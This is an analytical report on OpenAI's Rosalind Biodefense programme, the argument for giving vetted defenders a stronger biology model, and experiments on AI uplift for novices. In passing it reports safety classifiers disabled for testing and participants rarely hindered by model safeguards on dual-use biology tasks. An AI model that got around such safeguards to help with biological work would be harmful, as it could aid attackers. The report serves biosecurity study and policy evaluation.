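# Rosalind Biodefense and the case for giving defenders stronger biology AI

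## What Rosalind Biodefense is

Rosalind Biodefense is an OpenAI programme that gives outside developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's AI model for biology research, if they are building tools that protect people against epidemics and biological attacks. OpenAI launched the programme on 29 May 2026 and opened GPT-Rosalind the same day to selected US government and allied teams working on public health and biodefence.

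Organisations must apply to use GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI checks who they are, what they want the model for and how well they can secure the account. OpenAI calls this trusted access. *Request access*, the form for ordinary applicants during the model's preview period, requires research with a clear public benefit, sound internal oversight, and tight control over who logs in. The person who fills it in must also show a government ID.

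The counter exists because much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge or tool can serve protective and harmful ends. A locksmithing course, for example, helps people who are locked out of their homes, but it would also help a burglar. Similarly, a model that is good at explaining why a laboratory experiment failed could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

### Free access for developers of defensive tools

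Academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated bodies and "mission-driven" companies anywhere in the world can apply, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The terms in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* list small and medium-sized companies, so a large drug maker would presumably have to get access as an ordinary customer.

A successful applicant gets free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API, which lets a developer's own software send requests to a model. OpenAI also promises "launch support", without defining it. The only support the terms promise is use of the model, although applicants have to sketch a budget and describe what they could do with different levels of funding, as they might for a grant.

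The work has to be defensive. OpenAI names computer models of how a disease spreads, early detection of outbreaks, preparedness, and non-pharmaceutical interventions such as masks and cleaner indoor air, which slow infection without drugs. Medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used against a biological threat, also qualify.

So does screening, especially DNA synthesis screening. Customers can send some companies a genetic sequence as text and receive the DNA by post. Screening means that the company checks whether the sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate before it makes anything.

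Within these fields, OpenAI is mostly looking for projects in which a model makes routine research work faster or better, such as summarising literature, helping to design protocols, converting mismatched data sets to one format, running simulations and communicating results. A proposal should explain the problem, why AI is useful for it, what the team will build and what success would look like. Applicants also answer separate questions on biosecurity and access controls. OpenAI reviews proposals as they come in. It doesn't give detailed feedback to teams it turns down, but they can apply again. It expects every project to aim to share its results widely and favours applicants with a clear plan for doing so.

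OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 4 June, six days after the launch, excludes dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, experiments that make a germ more harmful or more contagious) from the approved uses. The exclusion also covers planning such work or fixing problems in it. The plan counts natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as biological threats, along with deliberate attacks, and includes harm to crops, livestock and ecosystems as well as to people.

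It is less clear how a finished tool may reach its users. OpenAI wants the programme to yield "products and interventions". But under the general rules in its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, current in November 2026, organisations may use the API for internal research tools but not for customer-facing products or external commercial applications. The page lists no exception for Rosalind Biodefense. Under these rules, a team could use GPT-Rosalind to design and test a screening system, but could not let outside laboratories query the model through it unless OpenAI agreed separate terms with the team.

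### Access for governments and other institutions

The government route gives public institutions direct access to the model for their own work, whether or not they build a tool for anyone else. A team needs an approved public-health or biodefence mission, and OpenAI mentions early warning systems, outbreak planning, diagnostics and countermeasure development as suitable uses. In the action plan, OpenAI adds that the task should have clear bounds, only authorised people should use the model, and experts should review the scientific output.

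Press coverage tended to treat the two offers as the same. The Miami Herald, for example, reported that both developers and government partners get free access. OpenAI promised sponsorship to developers but did not specify in its launch post whether governments would pay.

The first partners OpenAI named were Fourth Eon Biosecurity, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). Fourth Eon develops screening for DNA orders, and CEPI is an international partnership that funds vaccine development.

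OpenAI also told reporters that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies. Buntz (2026) reported this in *Research & Development World*, citing the company "on background" (without a named spokesperson), and added that OpenAI was moving to bring in federal agencies with a public-health focus. Axios published the story first, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches biodefense program*, a short summary of the Axios report, also attributes the news of the White House briefing to OpenAI. Neither the briefings nor the outreach to agencies amounts to government approval of the programme.

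### What GPT-Rosalind is

GPT-Rosalind is a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT, with further training in the life sciences. When a scientist types a question in ordinary language, the model can search papers and databases, write code to analyse a large file of genetic data, or compare protein sequences. It can also suggest a next experiment or help work out what went wrong with the last one, but people still have to do the experiments.

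The name honours Rosalind Franklin, whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) is mostly about drug discovery, and the early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. Biodefence was not OpenAI's main aim in building the model, and the biodefence programme came six weeks after the announcement. As of November 2026, OpenAI still described the model as most valuable in early research, when scientists form hypotheses and choose biological targets.

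How different is it from the company's general models? In raw ability, not very. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it released in June, by taking GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model, and training it further on life-science data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and safeguards, the two are comparable outside biology. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* has the scores inside it, all from OpenAI's own tests:

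| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Long analyses of genomic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |

The specialised model also used 31% fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, on the genomic analyses, which made them cheaper to run. But it scored below GPT-5.5 on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI says it had not specifically trained the model on virology. That gap is natural in a model for drug discovery but slightly odd in one for pandemic preparedness.

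The larger difference is which requests the model will answer. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", and contrasts it with GPT-5.5 on this point. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For other requests, the main safeguard is customer vetting. Much of what an approved team gains may therefore be answers that the public model would have withheld, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much those answers are worth.

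OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two risk thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reached High in biology and chemistry, but not Critical. OpenAI also treats GPT-5.5 as High, and it first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. The general public therefore already had a model with the same rating, but with tighter restrictions on its answers.

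### From April to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, at first only to qualified business customers in the United States. Rosalind Biodefense followed on 29 May. On 3 June, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and began accepting organisations from other countries. The action plan of 4 June made the biodefence programme part of a broader effort with five strands: access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and the measurement of results. OpenAI calls Rosalind Biodefense "one early pathway" within that effort.

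On 11 September OpenAI announced that GPT-Rosalind was available worldwide to eligible organisations. IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) had already reported worldwide availability in early June, but as a research preview, which ended in September. OpenAI set 5 October as the date for published prices to take effect. Since then, developers in Rosalind Biodefense have been able to use the model free, while other organisations can expect to pay.

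On 15 October, OpenAI announced a separate Academic Plan in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The plan gives eligible laboratories at US universities sponsored access to the model. It does not include the API, so an academic group that wants to build software on the model still needs Rosalind Biodefense or an institutional agreement with API approval.

The newest version is GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI documented on 30 October in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Customers know it as GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and few of them have access to it. OpenAI now sorts approved organisations into two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday scientific work and uses the 5.5 model under stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, requires a further review, and is the only tier with access to the new model. The help page does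 not list a tier for Rosalind Biodefense developers, so it is unclear whether joining the programme gives them access to the strongest version.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's general models have kept improving. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Protein design is specialist work, so a biology model's advantage over OpenAI's general models may not last long.

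The biodefence programme was still running in early December. On 3 December OpenAI's *Rosalind*, the product page for what is now a broader life-sciences brand, listed the programme's focus areas as early detection, preparedness, diagnostics, response and medical countermeasures.

### What is at issue

OpenAI argues that defenders should have strong biology AI before people who would misuse it do. The opposing concern is uplift, which is how much AI help increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task compared with what they could do without it. Suppose someone who has never baked bread gets help from an expert baker over the phone, and the loaf comes out well. The baker's advice, however good, provided uplift only if the loaf would have turned out worse with just the recipe on the back of the flour bag.

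A vetted developer might use GPT-Rosalind to catch a dangerous DNA order that would otherwise have gone through. But someone inside a vetted organisation might use it for harm, or a thief might steal an account. A good warning system also does little good if no health agency has the staff to act on it. The question is whether giving selected defenders this model makes society safer on balance.

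## OpenAI's argument for equipping defenders first

OpenAI calls its approach defensive acceleration. The term generally means speeding up protective uses of a technology so that they outpace harmful ones, which a government could do by funding a mask factory. In its launch post, OpenAI used the term more narrowly to mean making sure that the most advanced AI will "meaningfully advantage the people building society's defenses". Defensive acceleration in this sense depends on who gets a powerful tool and when.

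A company with a strong biology model has alternatives to giving defenders access first. It could withhold the model from everyone. Attackers would get no help from it, but neither would vaccine researchers, and the protection would last only until another developer released something similar. It could release the model to everyone, so that even a small public-health laboratory with no time to apply for access could use it, but so could anyone planning an attack. Or it could delay building a stronger model, which would give defenders more time to prepare with the tools they already have, though not much more if its competitors carry on.

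Defensive acceleration is a bet that if defenders get the capability now, they can use their lead over attackers to build something that will still protect people once the attackers have caught up.

A developer can mix these policies. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed a sliding scale for AI tools in cybersecurity, which they called "differential access". Their think tank, IAPS, says developers should promote low-risk capabilities as widely as they can, manage access to medium-risk ones while giving some defenders priority, and deny high-risk ones by default to all but a select group. GPT-Rosalind looks like managed access, since eligible organisations anywhere can apply. The newest version, which few customers can use, is closer to denial by default.

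### Where the idea came from

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces the hope of preventing harm by building defences first to the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in ancient China. They taught defensive warfare to cities under attack to make aggression impractical.

The modern version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that if a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, someone will probably develop it even if it is banned. But people may still be able to change the order in which technologies are developed. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective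 gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for regulators and research funders. Its model was clean energy, where people deliberately sped up a safer technology to limit the damage from an existing one. Sandberg, a co-author, notes that solar panels became about 20% cheaper each time the total number shipped doubled, so early support made later panels cheaper.

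The advice works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, and kept that conclusion in the final version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Sandberg adds that the approach is most promising for simple technologies that act directly on the problem, and less so for general-purpose ones, because their effects are hard to predict. It therefore suits better screening of DNA orders more than a model that will help with almost any question in biology.

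OpenAI's label is closer to "d/acc", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in a 2023 essay and developed in *d/acc* (2025). The d stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin wants people to build technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. The later essay describes an outbreak in 2042 that is stopped without anyone having to decide who can be trusted with anything. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus. Enough people put on a mask when the tester beeps, or stay at home when they are infected, that the disease dies out within two months.

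### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

OpenAI mentions none of these writers in its launch post or action plan, so any influence they had is inferred from the similarity of the ideas. It clearly shares the view that dangerous capabilities are hard to contain permanently, and that it therefore matters whether defences arrive first.

The largest change is that OpenAI is choosing which users of a technology to help, whereas Bostrom and Sandbrink's group were mostly choosing which technologies to speed up, such as a vaccine rather than a weapon. Bostrom did consider OpenAI's case in one sentence, writing that a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security unless it comes from countries "we identify as responsible", which then gain an edge over their enemies. OpenAI's argument has the same form, with vetted organisations in place of responsible countries. A finished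 vaccine protects people even if its maker turns out to be dishonest, but a dishonest user could do harm with a dual-use model, so much more depends on how well OpenAI picks its users.

The older proposals paired faster defence with slower offence, but OpenAI dropped most of the effort to slow offence. It keeps some answers from the public, but its action plan contains no commitment to delay stronger biology models, and it has released several since. Buterin's first essay also included little about slowing offence, and AI safety researchers objected that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, people have to slow down harmful technologies as well as speed up beneficial ones. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism of the essay. In 2025 he responded by favouring legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the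 world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

OpenAI also more or less reversed the decentralisation that Buterin argues for. Buterin wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, because he thinks the danger often comes from the centre. In Rosalind Biodefense, one company writes the criteria, vets the applicants, watches how they use the model and can cut them off. A reasonable reply is that decentralising the model itself would give it to attackers too, and that what defenders build with it, such as a better air filter, can still be decentralised and protect people who have no connection to OpenAI.

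*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic about the whole strategy. It considers a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and rely on defensive technology for safety. The defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, because an attacker needs only one gap. The paper does allow that the approach might avoid some risks. That would be enough to justify a biodefence programme, but not to justify giving up on the alternatives.

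### The argument in five premises

OpenAI never sets out its case step by step. Put together from the launch post and the June action plan, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI increases biological risk, and the capability will spread whatever OpenAI does.
2. The same capability makes defenders more productive.
3. Restricted access gives defenders a lead over attackers.
4. Vetting and monitoring keep the strong model away from attackers.
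5. Defenders can turn the lead into working protection before it runs out.

**Risk and spread.** OpenAI states most of this premise, in mild language. In the plan, it writes that the capabilities "have implications for biological security" and that it expects them "to continue diffusing across the ecosystem". It does not add that they will spread whatever OpenAI does. This matters because withholding its models or slowing down would look much better if OpenAI could keep the capability rare for years that way. If the capability does spread but adds little to the danger, which is a question for experiments on uplift, the programme would be less urgent. It could still be worthwhile, since OpenAI also wants to defend people against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

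OpenAI is most confident about productivity. It says it knows from its own evaluations that advanced models can "meaningfully assist biology workflows". But assisting a workflow doesn't necessarily produce a defence sooner. A model could halve the time a team spends reading papers without changing the finish date, if the team is waiting for a laboratory result anyway. OpenAI seems to accept this, as it also writes that practical use will determine how valuable the tools are. If defenders gain little, OpenAI is taking on the risks of wider access for little benefit.

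OpenAI only partly states the argument that defenders should have a lead. In the launch post, OpenAI says that defenders need "equally powerful tools", and in the next sentence that AI should give them an advantage. Those are different goals, because equal tools don't put anyone ahead.

The defenders' lead over attackers may be little more than access to answers that OpenAI's public models refuse to give. It lasts only until attackers can get those answers elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's oversight. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long that will take. Far more people than the defenders have this access, because OpenAI also gives it to drug makers and academic laboratories. Many of these users are presumably looking for cancer drugs.

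If the model has no lead over other models, an attacker could use one of those instead, while the restrictions would still shut out a small clinic that couldn't meet the security requirements. That would strengthen the case for releasing the model to everyone.

The plan aims to keep attackers out through managed access, oversight within each organisation, monitoring, and the power to narrow or revoke access. OpenAI says that such measures "can reduce misuse risk", which is a modest claim and probably true. But the argument works only if the measures hold the remaining risk below the benefit that defenders get from the model, and OpenAI doesn't say that they do.

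The most dangerous premise to be wrong about is that vetting will keep attackers out. If defenders gain less than OpenAI hopes, or their lead is short, the main result is wasted effort. If vetting fails, the programme itself helps an attacker by giving them a model that OpenAI trained to answer sophisticated biology questions.

OpenAI's argument assumes, without saying so, that defenders can turn the model's help into working protection before their lead expires. OpenAI acknowledges that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, clinical systems, public-health operations and trust. A language model supplies none of these. The time needed must vary a good deal from tool to tool, since a screening company can update its software much sooner than a drug maker can deliver a vaccine. If the assumption is wrong, defenders will have promising designs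 but no working protection when an attack comes.

Even if each of the five premises is plausible alone, it is harder for all of them to be true together. Tight vetting keeps attackers out, but it also leaves fewer defenders to do the work. If the capability spreads faster, society needs defences more urgently but has less time to build them. OpenAI's argument is strongest if the capability spreads at a moderate pace, because most defences will come too late if attackers will have it within weeks, and OpenAI could be much more careful about who gets it now if attackers won't have it for decades.

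### The action plan

The first of the five actions in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* is to give defenders trusted access, including through Rosalind Biodefense, and the second is to speed up medical countermeasures. OpenAI will favour projects in which expert partners can check the model's output and turn it into scientific progress, and it asks governments to name the threats that matter most.

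Under the third action, on early warning, OpenAI wants to help experts notice outbreaks sooner. It mentions metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, without deciding beforehand which germ to look for. It also mentions combining clinical, farm and environmental data to look for anything unusual. OpenAI says such systems should strengthen existing surveillance bodies rather than displace them.

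The fourth action covers diagnostics, preparedness and response, including better respirators and cleaner air. OpenAI proposes testing AI tools in preparedness exercises, where experts can see whether they help a health agency plan faster or better. The fifth action is to measure how much the models could help with misuse and how much they improve defence. OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings unless doing so would reveal dangerous information.

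OpenAI bans dangerous gain-of-function research in a footnote to the early-warning action. It takes its definition of "dangerous" from US Executive Order 14292, or whatever federal framework replaces it. One advantage of a clear outside definition is that OpenAI can't rewrite it to suit itself. But a future US administration could loosen or tighten the rule for every user in the world, including those in countries with quite different laws.

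OpenAI leaves much of the hard work to others. It asks governments to fund testing facilities, reform procurement and support manufacturing, including the spare capacity a country needs in an emergency. That division of labour is fair, because an AI company can't run a vaccine factory. But it means the last premise of the argument depends largely on institutions that have made no promises in the plan.

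OpenAI defines success as stronger institutions, a faster scientific response, more effective countermeasures, earlier warning and a better-prepared world. It writes that better models and new programmes aren't enough, and that people should measure its work "against those outcomes". By this demanding standard, the number of teams with access to GPT-Rosalind doesn't show success by itself. But OpenAI gives no baseline, target or deadline for any of the outcomes, so it would be hard to show that the plan had failed. Serious pandemics are also rare, and a decade without one might be due more to luck than to preparation. The exercises are probably the most useful idea here, because an agency can run one this year with and without AI and compare the results.

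### How far the comparison with cyber defence holds

The biodefence plan closely resembles OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which was published in April, the month before Rosalind Biodefense launched. Both plans have five parts. In the cybersecurity plan, OpenAI would spread defensive tools widely, coordinate with government and industry, secure its own models, monitor how customers use them, and help ordinary people protect themselves. The company calls this approach "controlled acceleration" and rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few chosen partners.

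OpenAI's reasoning is the same in both plans, but blunter in the cyber plan. In the latter, OpenAI writes that cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that the question is whether democratic societies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors catch up.

Part of the analogy is sound. In both fields, attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge, and a company can identify and vet legitimate professionals. It also makes sense in both to ask for stronger checks as the model becomes more capable or refuses fewer requests.

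In the cyber plan, OpenAI could point to criminals already using AI to write phishing messages and develop malicious software. The biodefence plan refers to "the possibility of deliberate misuse" but gives no example of an attack, so its argument rests on a forecast rather than on evidence of current misuse.

Defenders' work also differs between software and biology. Finding a flaw in a program is often a large part of the work of fixing it, whereas learning how a virus might become more dangerous does not provide a vaccine. One repair by a big software company can also protect millions of customers.

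OpenAI's cyber plan is also meant to reach more people than its biodefence plan. In the cyber plan, OpenAI argues that the public will benefit most from raising everyone's security, not from "helping a handful of chosen users". It says people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. It also plans to work through security companies and other intermediaries to help hospitals and water utilities that are too small to run an advanced model themselves. The biodefence plan has no section for ordinary users, which is understandable because a household has little use for expert advice on virology. The public will therefore benefit from that plan only if a vetted team finishes something and somebody delivers it.

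The cyber plan has a whole section on preventing leaks, betrayal by insiders, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The biodefence plan has no equivalent section, and this omission is harder to explain, because a thief who copied GPT-Rosalind would escape the vetting and monitoring altogether. OpenAI may well apply the same security to both, but it would have been natural to say so in a plan that depends on keeping the model out of the wrong hands.

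Criticism of the cyber programmes applies almost unchanged to biology. In a 2026 article in Lawfare, the IAPS team compared OpenAI's programme with a narrower one from Anthropic, a rival AI company, and wrote that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity in the organisations that need it most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that companies design these schemes without a full view of the threat, whereas the US government has access to classified intelligence. The same is presumably true of biological weapons. OpenAI can judge whether a proposal is sensible and the applicant respectable, but it is poorly placed to know which defence the country is most likely to need.

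In one way, though, the case for defensive acceleration is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Much of the money spent on cyber defence is needed only because of hackers, but new diseases will keep appearing even if nobody ever attacks. Warning systems and faster vaccine development would help against those too.

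## Biological uplift and what experiments have found

The first premise of OpenAI's argument is that AI increases biological risk. Researchers can test part of this by giving some people an AI model, giving others the same resources without it, and comparing how far they get. Two studies from February 2026 did this with models from roughly the same months of 2025. Novices did much better with AI on computer-based biology problems, but AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work in a real laboratory.

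### Defining uplift

The size of any uplift depends on the baseline, which is the help people would have had without the AI. Researchers usually compare AI plus the internet with the internet alone, because almost anyone planning an attack would use the internet. A comparison with no help at all would count information already available online as uplift from the model. For a decision about one new model, such as GPT-Rosalind, it makes more sense to use the stricter baseline of what people could already do with the models on the market. Neither of the February studies used that baseline.

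Some people use "uplift" more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. By that definition, a model could provide uplift even if nobody achieved more with it.

How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. A novice has the most to learn but also the most ways to fail. A trained biologist may be stuck on only one or two steps, and the review suggests that experts could use AI to work in a neighbouring field. A state weapons programme already has specialists, laboratories and years to work, so a model might save it time without changing whether it succeeds.

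Uplift can also differ between the knowledge, planning and hands-on stages of biology, and help with one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Similarly, a chatbot could help a learner driver pass the theory test and plan a sensible route, but the learner might still stall at the first junction.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model usually tackles alone, so the score doesn't show whether a person using the model can ask the right question, spot a wrong answer and carry out the advice. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for example, uses a simulator to score models' plans for joining pieces of DNA, and acknowledges that this doesn't measure whether the models improve results in the lab.

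Real-world risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get materials and a place to work, whether anyone stops them, and how well society copes if they succeed. If a novice's chance of success is one in a million, a tool could double it and add almost nothing to the risk.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit Active Site ran the study and describes it in a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

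The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had spent no more than two weeks doing relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Both could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off.

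The work imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus in cells
- measuring an amount of RNA

The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, and the main measure of success was finishing all three. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method themselves, then pick supplies from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

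Four people in the AI group finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table shows the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Task | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
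| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The intervals are very wide. For the core sequence, the data are reasonably compatible with a success rate with AI anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But a single marginal result like this is fairly weak evidence, especially since Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without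 adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people who missed sessions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 steps along the way, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. AI probably helped people a little, especially in getting started.

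Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Heavy users of the models did no better at keeping cells alive than light users.

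### How much the trial can settle

The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. At the low success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

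Outside experts had expected more too. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the results, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

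The trial's participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they also had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and presumably cared less about the outcome than an attacker would. It's hard to say which set of differences matters more.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, helped fund the study, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic helped design it. Their involvement is less worrying because the researchers registered the main outcome before participants started work, and an independent statistician handled the randomization.

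The trial's age is a bigger problem. One of the researchers notes, in a personal account published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. By December 2026 the leading models were several generations newer, and people had had another year of practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

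So neither the trial nor higher benchmark scores show how much a late-2026 model would help a novice in a laboratory. Mid-2025 models were already beating most virologists on written tests, and many people therefore expected the trial to find a large effect.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of "in silico" biology problems, which are done on a computer and need no laboratory. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

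With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The increase in accuracy is far larger than any seen in the laboratory.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to troubleshoot practical virology experiments. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The novices had some advantage in the comparison, because they had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

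AI didn't help on one long virology design problem, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given all the participants the key paper. The result may not mean much, as they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. But it would make sense if AI was most useful for finding the right information and added less once people had it.

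People often got less out of the models than they could have. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices using AI scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the model's answers. Many people didn't know when to trust the model, probably because they couldn't judge its answers themselves. This suggests that uplift could grow as people get better at using the models, even if the models don't improve.

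The models' safeguards did little to prevent the gain. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the AI-assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Some of these participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, so the true share who had none could be lower.

Participants in the two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Either the physical work itself added the difficulty, or the models' advice was worse for laboratory tasks.

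### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people assumed the first explanation was correct. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A chatbot can describe how healthy cells look under a microscope, but recognising them takes experience.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. Their team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the task on which the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group.

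Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

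The models often gave incorrect advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

That seems likely, but the 41% probably overstates how well an average novice would do with correct instructions. The people who chose the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Even with a workable plan, more than half failed this task, which was one of three in the core sequence.

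### Scores in late 2026

The newest independent figures are in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026. SecureBio tested OpenAI's flagship general model before its release in November. An early version, with OpenAI's biological classifiers disabled, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

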